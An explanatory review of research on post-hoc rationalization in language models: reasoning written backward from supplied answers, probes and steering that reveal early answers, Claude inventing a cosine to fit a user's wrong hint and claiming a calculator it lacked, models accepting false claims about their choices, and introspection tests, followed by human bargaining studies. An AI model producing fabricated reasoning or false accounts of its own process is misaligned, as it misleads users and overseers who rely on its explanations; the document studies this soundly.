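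Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's content words that reappear in the reasoning, with more weight on rare words and none on words already in the question. A model can lower this score by choosing different words while still writing towards the answer it was given.

Trajectory anchoring is the average drop in uncertainty about the next word when the answer becomes visible. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, written H. If two words are equally likely to come next, the entropy is 1 bit. For four equally likely words it is 2 bits, for eight it is 3, and if one word is certain it is 0. With Q for the question, A for the answer and r₁ to r_T for the words of the reasoning,

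Trajectory anchoring = (1/T) × Σₜ [ H(rₜ | Q, r₁…rₜ₋₁) − H(rₜ | Q, A, r₁…rₜ₋₁) ].

Suppose a text about 391 has only three words to predict, and the visible answer is "not prime, because 17 × 23 = 391".

| Word to predict | Equally likely words without the answer | Equally likely words with the answer | Drop in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first number to try | 8 (3 bits) | 4 (2 bits) | 1 bit |
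| The number that divides 391 | 4 (2 bits) | 1 (0 bits) | 2 bits |
| "Exactly" or "evenly" | 2 (1 bit) | 2 (1 bit) | 0 bits |

The trajectory anchoring of this text is (1 + 2 + 0) / 3 = 1 bit per word. Both columns use the same text, but the model scoring it has different information in each. Real texts are long, so the researchers calculated the drop at five points in each one.

Probabilistic anchoring measures how much the reasoning helps a model predict the answer. If the model's uncertainty about each word of the answer averages 2 bits given the question alone and 1.9 bits given the question and reasoning together, the reasoning has removed 5% of the uncertainty.

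Peng and colleagues compared an ordinary request for reasoning with two requests that told the model not to reveal or hint at the answer. The second of these added that the "Almighty Ruler" would severely punish any leak. The table also includes the skeleton method, which the researchers designed to reduce anchoring, and texts that the model wrote without seeing the answer.

| How the model wrote the reasoning | Trajectory anchoring (× 100) | Probabilistic anchoring |
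|---|---|---|
| Without seeing the answer | 2.3 | 0.3% |
| Ordinary request | 31.5 | 5.8% |
| Told to hide the answer | 34.7 | 5.6% |
| Told to hide it, with a threat | 34.7 | 5.5% |
| Skeleton method | 22.8 | 4.6% |

Telling the model to hide the answer lowered word overlap slightly, from 41.9 to about 40 on a scale of 0 to 100, but raised trajectory anchoring. Peng and colleagues compare this with the psychologist Daniel Wegner's finding that people told not to think of a white bear think of it more. They suggest that a model has to keep checking its words against the answer to avoid mentioning it. They list ways to test this explanation inside the model, such as measuring its attention to the answer, but leave the tests to others.

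The rise is also uncertain. On a common scale of 0 to 100, it was about 5 points for Qwen3-4B but only about 1 for the larger Qwen3-8B. An earlier version of the work used a different measure, and most of the apparent increase disappeared when the researchers recalculated it against texts written without the answer. There is stronger evidence that hiding the answer does not reduce the model's dependence on it.

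A genuine derivation scored against its own conclusion would not get zero on either measure. The solver's text about 391 makes "not prime" almost certain, and knowing the factors makes the 17 in that text easier to predict. The low scores for texts written without the answer don't show that genuine derivations score low against their own conclusions, because the researchers scored those texts against Qwen3-Max's response rather than the answer the smaller model was working towards. The gap between 2.3 and 31.5 may therefore reflect a difference between those two answers as well as the fact that the smaller model hadn't seen Qwen3-Max's.

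The measures also work better on groups of texts than on single ones. When the researchers divided texts into high and low on each measure, 38% of those from the ordinary request were low on both, like a typical text written without the answer. An observer couldn't reliably identify these as written backward from the answer.

Other models' judgements were also unclear. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 read a sample of the texts alongside the answers and rated how answer-driven they seemed. Claude rated the texts that hid the answer very slightly more answer-driven than the ordinary ones, and GPT-5.4 rated them slightly less so. All the texts they rated were written backward from the answer, so the ratings don't show whether the models could tell such a text from a genuine derivation.

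### Training on reasoning written from a known answer

These marks matter to developers because models learn from reasoning written backward from a known answer. The practice goes back to *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which aimed to improve a model by training it on its own reasoning. The researchers had the model, GPT-J, attempt each question, trained it on the attempts that ended in the correct answer, and repeated the cycle.

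This alone taught the model nothing about questions it kept getting wrong. For those, the researchers marked the correct answer in the prompt and asked the model for reasoning that led to it, a step they called rationalization. One example asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, with "grocery cart" marked as correct. The researchers removed the mark before training, so the model learned from the text as if it had worked out the answer on its own.

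The method worked well on questions like those in the training set. After 16 rounds, GPT-J added numbers of up to five digits with 89.5% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for a version trained on the answers alone. Accuracy rose especially quickly with rationalization. On common-sense questions the model reached 72.5%, about the same as a model 30 times larger trained to give answers directly. But Zelikman and colleagues kept any reasoning that ended in the right answer without checking the steps, which is a weak filter when the model can copy the answer from its prompt.

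Peng and colleagues looked for harm on harder and less familiar questions. They had a large model write backward reasoning for 100,000 chatbot questions, then trained smaller models on it. The table shows scores on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 30-problem competition.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 70.0% | 73.3% |
| Ordinary backward-written reasoning | 33.3% | 56.7% |
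| Reasoning that hides the answer | 35.0% | 52.5% |
| Reasoning that hides it, with a threat | 33.3% | 49.2% |
| Skeleton method | 40.0% | 56.7% |
| Skeleton method with a trained writer | 44.2% | 59.2% |

The researchers think that models trained on backward-written reasoning learn a direct, confident style that works when the writer already knows the answer but not when the model has to find it. The large fall in scores isn't a clean test of that idea, because the training questions contained little competition mathematics, and training on ordinary forward reasoning about the same questions might also have lowered scores. A smaller experiment compared the two kinds of training on open-ended chatbot questions. Training on ordinary reasoning from a strong model gave a score of 45.2 and training on backward-written reasoning gave 44.0, a much smaller difference.

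With the skeleton method, the model first writes an outline. Each line has a label, such as "plan", "infer" or "backtrack", and describes a step without giving its result. For example, a line might say "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5". The model then writes the full reasoning from the outline. In the stronger version, the researchers first trained a large model to write in this form, then trained the other models on its texts.

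The skeleton method did better than hiding the answer on every reported benchmark, but the model can still see the answer throughout, and the text still depends on it. When the researchers swapped the answer and had the model write again, the wording changed almost as much with the skeleton method as without it (0.80 versus 0.81 on a measure of wording change).

Training can also produce a case in which the wording gives an observer nothing to go on. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on puzzles such as date arithmetic, with the correct answer added to each question. They trained a comparison model on the same reasoning but left the answers out of the questions. Both models therefore learned to write the same kind of text. To tell them apart, the researchers compared the probability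 of the model's answer with the reasoning, p, and without it, p₀:

Necessity = (log p − log p₀) / −(log p + log p₀)

The score is 0.97 if a model gives its answer with probability 0.9 after reasoning and 0.001 without it, and 0 if the probability is 0.9 either way. Liu and colleagues report that this score and two related ones could distinguish the models they had deliberately altered. They treat all reasoning written with the answer in view as post hoc, though a model could ignore the supplied answer and solve the problem itself. A model that found the question easy and reached the answer itself would also be expected to score low, so the score bears on whether the model needed its reasoning, not on who supplied the answer.

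### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

Researchers who can see a model's activations can examine those instead of relying on its words. Cox and colleagues built their probes from activations recorded just before the model began reasoning. They averaged the activations for questions it went on to answer "yes" and subtracted the average for questions it answered "no", which gave them a direction in activation space. The more closely a new question's activations align with that direction, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes".

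The probe score is the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" question above a random "no" question, so guessing scores 0.5. The table compares it with how many percentage points writing out the reasoning added to accuracy. Both columns are averages over the five models.

| Task | Probe score before any reasoning | Accuracy gained from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | 1.2 points |
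| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Judging whether sports sentences are plausible | 0.910 | 9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 9.7 points |

These averages only roughly fit Cox and colleagues' view that models work out logical answers while they write. Reasoning helped almost as much on the sports questions as on logic, yet the probes predicted the sports answers well. Within the logic task, some models showed the opposite pattern. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning (24 points) and had the most predictable answers (0.88), while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the least predictable ones (0.69). A weak model's answers may be hard to predict because they are erratic, rather than because the model works them out step by step.

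An answer that researchers can read from a model early with a probe may still be well founded. One of the anachronism questions describes a man speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima, and anyone can see the problem without written steps. The prompts contained no hints, so the models had reached their answers themselves. Probe readings showed that they had often settled on an answer early, but a probe of this kind would give the same reading if someone else had supplied the answer.

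A model can settle on an answer early and still change it. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with three dots, the models changed no more than 20% of their answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when the researchers substituted reasoning that pointed to the opposite conclusion, the models changed 52 to 78% of their answers to questions about anachronisms, which they hadn't needed reasoning to answer.

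### Pushing a model towards the other answer

A direction in a model's activations can predict its answer without affecting it, so Cox and colleagues took questions a model had answered correctly and pushed its activations towards the opposite answer as it wrote. A large enough push in any direction can confuse a model into guessing, which would change about half its answers to yes-or-no questions. They therefore compared these pushes with equally large ones in random directions at right angles to the probe's. Pushes along the probe's direction changed more answers in every case. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, where the random pushes left most answers unchanged.

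Pushing a model in this way hands it a wrong answer, so its reasoning had to contain an error to reach that answer. Sometimes the model invented a premise, as it did about Messi. When a question said that Mel finished above Ada in a golf tournament, the edited model wrote that this "means Ada finished above Mel", then agreed that Ada finished first. At other times its premises were true but its conclusion didn't follow. One model was told that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, repeated that fact, and then judged the statement that limes were the cheapest to be implausible.

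The two failures suggest different things about what the edit does. A false premise that fits the new answer suggests that the model can still reason well enough to build a case. When the premises stay true and only the conclusion changes, something other than the argument must have produced the conclusion, perhaps because the edit was still active when the model wrote it.

In a random sample of 200 faulty texts, GPT-5-mini classified 47 as having invented premises, 40 as drawing a conclusion that didn't follow from true premises, and 108 as having both faults. It judged the other 5 sound. Texts with both faults became more common as the pushes grew stronger. When GPT-5-mini classified the texts again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time. It was given the correct answer, which makes an error much easier to find.

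*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar effect in models from three families. A model's activations near the end of each answer option indicated whether the model treated that option as correct. Changing these activations led a model to invent reasoning for the option the researchers chose. Post-hoc reasoning was less common on multi-step mathematics questions.

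All five models in Cox and colleagues' main experiments are small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and none had been trained to reason at length. On GPT-OSS 20B, which had been, the probes scored considerably lower on everything except anachronisms. Pushing its activations changed its answers hardly more than random pushes did, even on anachronisms, where the probe scored above 0.9. The researchers suspect that such models rely more on what they write. Boppana and colleagues' probes found early answers in much larger reasoning models on recall questions. Training a model to reason therefore doesn't remove early commitment, but an early answer may have less influence on the final one.

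### Detecting answers that came from a hint

Training a probe to detect where an answer came from requires examples whose source is already known. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, created these by asking three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters thousands of multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint. They counted an answer as hint-driven if the model chose the hinted option only when the hint was present, and as agreement with the hint if it chose that option both times.

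The hints were an expert's opinion, an answer in the attached data, and a prefill that made it look as if the model had already answered. The prefill changed the most answers. Hints changed answers least often on algebra problems and most often on common-sense questions, where it is easier to make a case for several options.

For hints from experts and attached data, Mirtaheri and Belkin kept only cases in which the reasoning didn't contain the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata". They then trained probes to distinguish answers caused by the hint from answers that merely agreed with it. For comparison, they gave GPT-5-nano the whole text, including the hint, and asked whether the model would have chosen the same answer without the hint. A probe applied before the model had written anything did about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading the whole text. A probe applied at the end did better,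 though only slightly for Llama. GPT-5-nano is a small model, and a stronger one might have done as well as the later probe.

Predicting which hints will change the model's answer is harder, because the probe also has to rule out cases where the model won't follow the hint. Given one hint-driven case and one other case, the probes scored the hint-driven one higher 65 to 82% of the time. That is well above chance, but using the probes to flag rationalizing would produce many false alarms.

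Mirtaheri and Belkin hinted at every option in turn, including the correct one. A capable model would usually have chosen the correct option anyway, so the answers it gave because of a hint were mostly wrong, while the hinted answers it would have given anyway were mostly right. A probe could therefore do fairly well by detecting whether the option was plausible to the model, without detecting the hint's influence. The researchers say they don't yet know which features their probes use. They also trained a separate probe for each kind of hint and haven't tested the method on less explicit influences.

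The probes were more successful at identifying which option the hint had named. At the end of the reasoning, they recovered it more than 86% of the time for Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B. *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models* (2025) also found that the hinted option was predictable at that point in an earlier Qwen model. But the probes could recover the hint even when the model had rejected it, so a trace of the hint in the activations is evidence that the model registered it, not that the model used it.

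In one example, a probe on Qwen3-8B recovered an expert's suggested answer 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning, about 25% in the middle (chance level for four options), and 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it prepares to answer. That would fit an advocate who checks the assigned conclusion before finishing. However, the model can draw on the hint in the prompt at any point, so the dip doesn't rule out that the hint influenced individual sentences in the middle.

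### Working backward from a suggested result

The most direct evidence of backward reasoning comes from tracing how a model produced a particular number. In 2025, Anthropic reported that it had caught Claude making up reasoning to fit an incorrect hint to a hard math problem. Its researchers had developed a method that breaks a model's activations into features, which are patterns that often correspond to a recognizable idea such as "divide by 5", and maps how some features influence others.

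Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required finding cos(23423) and multiplying it by 5. The model can't calculate that cosine directly. When the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4, Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that multiplying by 5 gave 4. The written steps go from 0.8 to 4, but the model's internal features showed that it had worked in the opposite order, dividing the user's 4 by 5 to get 0.8.

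The researchers tested this by suppressing the features for "4", "5" and "divide by 5", and Claude's answer moved away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested result, Claude's reasoning changed to arrive at the new one. On a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, which Claude can work out, it found the correct root whatever the user suggested, and its features showed it calculating the square root of 64.

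Working backward from the user's suggestion produced a false step here. With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755, so anyone with a calculator could have found the mistake without looking inside the model. If the suggestion had been correct, working backward would have given the correct cosine, and the text would have looked exactly like a genuine calculation. Only the model's features could then have revealed the order in which Claude worked.

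Even when no one suggested an answer, Claude gave a false account of where its number came from. It claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, but the number seems to have been a guess. The researchers found no calculation among the features, though their method captures only part of what a model does and could have missed one.

Tracing features in this way can distinguish working backward from calculating and from guessing, which a probe for early answers can't do. But the researchers studied only a few prompts and already had a clear idea of what they might find. Their method also doesn't explain why Claude used the user's figure, because it doesn't trace what makes a model attend to particular parts of the prompt.

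## Whether a model can tell its own answers from supplied ones

Tracing a model's features can reveal that it worked backward, but most users have only the model's own account. Someone who reached an answer should know things about it that an advocate for the same answer doesn't. Researchers can compare a model with an outsider, as Nisbett and Wilson did with people, by having a second model explain the first one's behaviour. If the first model explains its behaviour better, it may have privileged access, meaning information about itself that an observer of its inputs and outputs lacks.

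### Whose explanation predicts the model better

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, score an explanation by how much it helps someone predict the model's answers. In one task, a model reads a short description of a patient, answers whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. The researchers then pick a similar patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two details. Five other models predict the first model's answer about the new patient, once knowing only its answer about the original patient and once after also reading its explanation. An explanation that gives the patient's age as the deciding factor should help when the new patient is older.

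Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. A negative gain means the explanations made the predictions worse. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

An explanation can help predict a model's answers without containing any self-knowledge. Any competent reader could point out which of a patient's symptoms suggest heart disease, and that would help predict any competent model's answers. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

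| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points |

The models' own explanations did better in every family, even when the other model was stronger, and none of the differences is likely to be due to chance. But the other models' explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. If the predictors start out wrong on 30% of questions, a three-point advantage gives them about one more correct prediction in a hundred.

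Part of this advantage may come from reasoning the models wrote out rather than from introspection. Most of them write out their reasoning before answering, and they may be able to draw on it when they explain themselves. The Gemma 3 models, which don't do this, still had an advantage, but it was the smallest.

Resemblance between models could also explain some of this effect. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) describes an objection that Song and colleagues made to earlier work of this kind. They found that a model predicts other models better the more they resemble it, and that it predicts itself about as well as this pattern would suggest, since it resembles itself most. Mayne and colleagues took all their substitute explanations from other model families, so their comparison can't separate self-knowledge from resemblance. The substitutes also came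 from models that had chosen the same answer themselves. Explanations from models that had been assigned the answer might have helped the predictors less.

Between 5 and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. GPT-5.2 wasn't following the principle it cited, though the principle sounds reasonable and a bystander could have suggested it.

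### Training models to explain themselves

Models might have more information about themselves than they report when simply asked. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". They then asked the model whether its answer would change without the hint and, if so, to what. They could check each reply by removing the hint.

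Before training, Qwen got both parts right 8.9% of the time, largely because it nearly always said its answer would stay the same. After training on examples of its own behaviour, it got 83.4% right. A Llama model of similar size, trained on the same examples about Qwen, got 58.1%. In another task, the two models predicted how Qwen's output would change if researchers replaced some of its activations with those from a different sentence. Qwen scored 64.0% and Llama 54.1%.

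In a third task, models described what kind of text activates a particular feature inside Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B had no advantage over closely related models, scoring 76.2 out of 100 while its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, scored 77.0. Qwen scored 70.3, and a Llama model with nearly nine times as many parameters scored 74.1 at best. Having similar activations seems to have mattered more than being the same model, which fits Song and colleagues' objection. An outsider with a different kind of network would still be at a disadvantage.

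In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison and found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. An AI investigator looked through models' replies, mostly to real chatbot conversations, for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigator renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Each was trained on about 24,000 examples about itself and, separately, on the same number about the other model. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other did. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training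 and saw only the transcript, did at least about as well as any of them.

The two studies used much the same pair of models but different tasks. Li and colleagues tested how one kind of cue, always in the same place, affected a one-letter answer, while Karvonen and colleagues tested thousands of behaviours with varied causes in free-form replies. The models in Karvonen and colleagues' study had to answer only yes or no, whereas those in Li and colleagues' study also had to name the new answer. This last difference can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen also beat Llama when Li and colleagues scored only whether the answer would change (87.0 versus 70.5).

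Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile. An earlier study by Binder and colleagues found no such advantage on hints with a different pair of models. Alternatively, any model may have to learn how the target generally behaves before private information helps. This takes little training with a single kind of hint, but 24,000 examples may not be enough for thousands of different behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues' method also selects behaviour whose cause an outside investigator could find by editing the prompt, so privileged access may add less.

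In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of how it had behaved before the training began, with a penalty for changing its behaviour. Its behaviour shifted somewhat anyway, so the old explanations no longer fitted for some questions. On those questions, the model's explanations matched its new behaviour rather than its old behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals, although it had seen no explanations of the new behaviour. When all the training explanations described a Llama model instead, Qwen still described its own behaviour better than Llama's, though its accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%.

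Changes to Qwen's activations that shifted its answer tended to shift its explanation in the same direction (correlation 0.89, where 1 is perfect). The training therefore seems to have connected the explanations to the processing that produces the answers. This depended on the penalty, without which the model's behaviour drifted further and its explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new. Guo and colleagues also trained and tested each model on only one kind of cue.

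A model could do well on most of these tasks without knowing why it gave its original answer. If asked what it would have said without the hint, it can reconsider the question while ignoring the hint. It has an advantage over an outsider because it runs the same network that produced the original answer. Lindsey prefers to call this self-modelling or self-simulation, and reserves "introspection" for access to internal states.

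### Whether there was an earlier choice to report

A language model can accurately report an earlier choice only if it made one, and whether it did isn't always clear. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to pick a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". A few turns later, the user asks for the number, and the model outputs 7.

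Suppose the model's software always picks the most likely next word up to that last question, then picks at random among the likely words. If the user asks the same questions in every run of the game, the text and the model's internal state are identical until then. Yet the model may say 7 in one run and 3 in another. It can't have secretly chosen 7 in the first run and 3 in the second, because nothing differed between the runs until it wrote the number. It may have been more likely to say 7 all along, but if it now explains why it picked 7, it is giving reasons for a choice it has only just made.

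However, Cox and colleagues' probes could often predict a model's yes-or-no answer before it wrote any reasoning. In those cases, the model has an earlier state that it could in principle consult when asked whether an answer was its own.

### Disowning an inserted word

Lindsey tested whether models consult such states. Lindsey gave a Claude model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but inserted a random word, such as "bread", in place of the model's answer. When then asked whether it had meant to say that word, Claude typically said it was an accident.

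Lindsey then repeated the test after adding the activation pattern for "bread" to Claude Opus 4.1's activations at a point before the inserted reply. Claude now said it had meant the word and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. It then called this reason bizarre and took it back, but in a test with another word, it confidently defended the reason it had invented.

Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, adding the matching concept made Claude less likely to call the word an accident. For comparison, Lindsey also ran trials with an unrelated concept. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study. Adding the concept only during the follow-up question had no similar effect, so Claude didn't accept "bread" just because it was thinking about bread when it replied.

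Claude's verdict therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the words in the conversation. It may have remembered an intention, or it may have estimated how likely it was to say "bread", using activations that now made the word seem likely. Either way, it used information that a reader of the transcript wouldn't have. But that information helped it only to decide whether the word was its own. Its explanation of where the word came from was false, much like the reasons people gave for choosing a face they had rejected.

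### Detecting an oddity and guessing its content

In another of Lindsey's experiments, the user told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" into its activations and asked whether it noticed one. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that such models detect only that something is unusual, then guess the concept.

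They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two very large open models, one Qwen and one Llama. At the best injection point, Qwen reported an injected thought in 53.9% of its coherent replies. It named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any injection point. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. If the models had partly recognized the injected concepts, their wrong guesses should have been related to those concepts.

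Lederman and Mahowald separated detecting from naming in other ways too. When they placed the concept word earlier in the conversation, naming improved more than detection did. When they stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen detected it about as often but mentioned the right concept much less often, at least for injections in the later layers. Wrong guesses usually came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. This suggests the continuing injection gradually pushed Qwen towards the right word.

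Even the detection is uncertain. Under one of the stronger injections, Qwen also said 29% of the time that it felt as if it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, and it never reported them in 30 trials without an injection. But some of its positive reports may still reflect a general readiness to say yes to strange questions.

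Lederman and Mahowald compare their results to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which there is a real signal that something has happened and the explanation is invented afterwards. This account fits Claude's false story about bread well. It fits Claude's decision to accept the word less well, because a signal that registered only oddity would not distinguish the matching concept from an unrelated one. But the added concept might have made the word seem more likely without Claude recognizing the concept. The two studies also used different models and tasks.

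### Disowning an inserted opinion

Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, used a less crude method than inserting one strange word: they inserted fluent arguments about minor preferences, such as whether indie games are better than blockbusters. They used only questions that a model answered the same way across seven different wordings, and in the main test the inserted text argued for the other option. The researchers recorded whether the model went back to its usual preference, and also asked it directly whether someone else had inserted any of its earlier text.

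Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on the method, and never disowned its own text. With the most helpful prompting, it detected 95% of inserted reasoning. But warning models in advance about possible insertions also led them to disown more of their own text.

Claude Opus 4.5 often recognized the insertion without going back to its original answer, or went back without recognizing the insertion. The table shows how often this happened.

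| Inserted text | Went back to its preference but claimed the text | Disowned the text but kept to its position |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reasoning | 25% | 11% |
| Opening words of a reply | 12% | 28% |
| Complete earlier reply | 28% | 4% |

The two responses also depended on different cues. When Wang and colleagues had another model reword the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models detected it much more often, but they were not consistently more likely to go back to their original answer. Detection fell when models wrote the inserted text by imitating examples of their own replies. Whether a model went back depended mainly on whether the text opposed its preference. In all eight models in the main test, the odds of taking a position contrary to the text were at least six times higher when the text opposed the model's preference. Preference affected detection less, and less consistently.

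A model that goes back to its original answer may therefore not have detected any tampering with its text. It may just be answering again and arriving at its usual answer. Detection seems to depend partly on whether the text matches the model's usual style. An outsider who knew the model's writing well could make the same comparison, so this kind of detection isn't good evidence of privileged access.

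Results on longer records of AI work support this reading. On software tasks, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to label work as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled almost everything as not its own, including most of its own successful work. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had accidentally left in GPT-5.2's messages, and its judgements changed substantially when the researchers removed the tags.

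When Wang and colleagues replaced part of a conversation and asked the model only to continue, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were the only models that ever remarked on the replacement, and they rarely did. A user would normally see the model adopt or abandon the inserted position without mentioning that it hadn't written the text.

### Choice blindness in models

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the choice-blindness experiments for people and models. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot replies and chose the better one. On some trials, the next page presented the rejected reply as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify the choice. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One person chose an accurate explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected reply as specific and accurate, although it called Lucifer a planet.

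Wu gave a similar task to 15 models. After a model had chosen one reply and explained why, the user calmly thanked it for preferring the other and asked what made that one stronger. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time. In an earlier trial, DeepSeek-V3 called one reply "unhelpful and repetitive". When the user said it had preferred that reply, the model agreed and praised the reply as "focused, clear, and relevant".

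Most of the models did far better than the people, but they had an easier task. The models could catch the false claim by rereading their first answer, which stayed in the conversation, while the people had no record of their choice. When Wu let models state only which reply they preferred, without giving reasons, four of the 15 accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, even though its actual choice was still in the conversation. Six models continued to catch nearly every false claim. Models were also more likely to accept the claim when their original preference had been weak.

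Even when the user correctly stated the model's preference, the median model gave in to pressure to change its mind 91.4% of the time. So a model that defends an answer it didn't choose may have misread the record, or it may be going along with the user.

A test closer to the card trick would change the record, as Wang and colleagues did when they inserted a complete earlier reply. To detect the change, a model has to recognize that the position or style is not its own, or use whatever remains of its earlier activations.

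Telling a model who wrote an answer can also affect how firmly the model sticks to it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model that could see its earlier answer was less willing to change its mind than one that couldn't. This reluctance disappeared when researchers told the model that the earlier answer came from a different model of similar size. It then changed its mind 33.2% of the time with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, a difference that could be due to chance.

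## What arguing for an assigned answer does to belief and persuasion

People who are assigned an answer can come to believe it by arguing for it. Those who do may sound as sincere as people who reached the same answer themselves, but they may also misjudge their chances of winning. Those who remain unconvinced may argue less effectively because of their doubts.

### Bargainers who know their side

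Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, had 98 business students negotiate in pairs over a motorcycle accident. Each pair had a plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and a defendant, with the roles assigned at random. Both students read the same 27 pages of evidence and testimony, then guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the same file. They had 30 minutes to settle, and each paid $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they didn't settle, the defendant owed the plaintiff the judge's award, which was $30,560.

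In the 26 pairs that received no further instructions, the plaintiffs' guesses were $21,783 higher than the defendants' on average, and 35% of the pairs failed to settle. Both students in each pair knew they had the same file, and both earned a reward for guessing accurately, so missing information and bluffing don't easily explain the gap. Across the whole experiment, guesses differed by an average of $41,800 in the pairs that failed to settle, compared with $6,562 in those that settled.

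The bias seems to begin while people are reading. In a version of the experiment that the group published in 1995, some of the 94 participants learned their side only after finishing the file. Their negotiations failed 6% of the time, compared with 28% when people knew their side from the start. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information. They also describe self-serving views of fairness among teachers' unions and school boards negotiating in Pennsylvania.

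Babcock and colleagues asked the other 23 pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing. This cut the average gap to $4,676, and only 4% of these pairs failed to settle. In the group's earlier research, telling people about the bias had not worked, because they expected it in their opponents but not in themselves. The instructions for the listing exercise also mentioned that judges often award less than plaintiffs expect and more than defendants expect. That hint may have changed the guesses directly, so listing weaknesses may not explain the whole reduction.

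### Debaters, lawyers and expert witnesses

Unlike students in a negotiation class, competitive debaters have a lot of practice at separating their beliefs from their role, because tournaments regularly make them argue for positions they don't hold. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. The tournaments assigned sides at random and gave teams 15 minutes to prepare.

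Just before each debate, the debaters estimated the probability that several factual statements were true. For a motion regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, one statement was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area. They also estimated the chance that their side of the motion would win most of the other simultaneous debates. Their own debate was excluded so that the estimate measured their view of the position rather than of their own skill.

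Before they knew their sides, the two groups of debaters held the same factual beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation, they were 7 percentage points apart on the facts and 6 points apart on which side would win in other debates, with each group leaning towards its own side. Adjudicators who answered the factual questions fell about halfway between the two groups, which suggests a typical debater had moved three or four points. At this stage, the assignment had no clear effect on how debaters divided money between charities, one of which supported a side of the motion.

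After an hour of debate, debaters knew of more arguments for the other side, but the gap between the two sides on the facts narrowed only to about 5 points, and the gap in confidence widened to about 8. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no reliable difference. More experienced debaters showed less bias about the facts, but not about which side would win.

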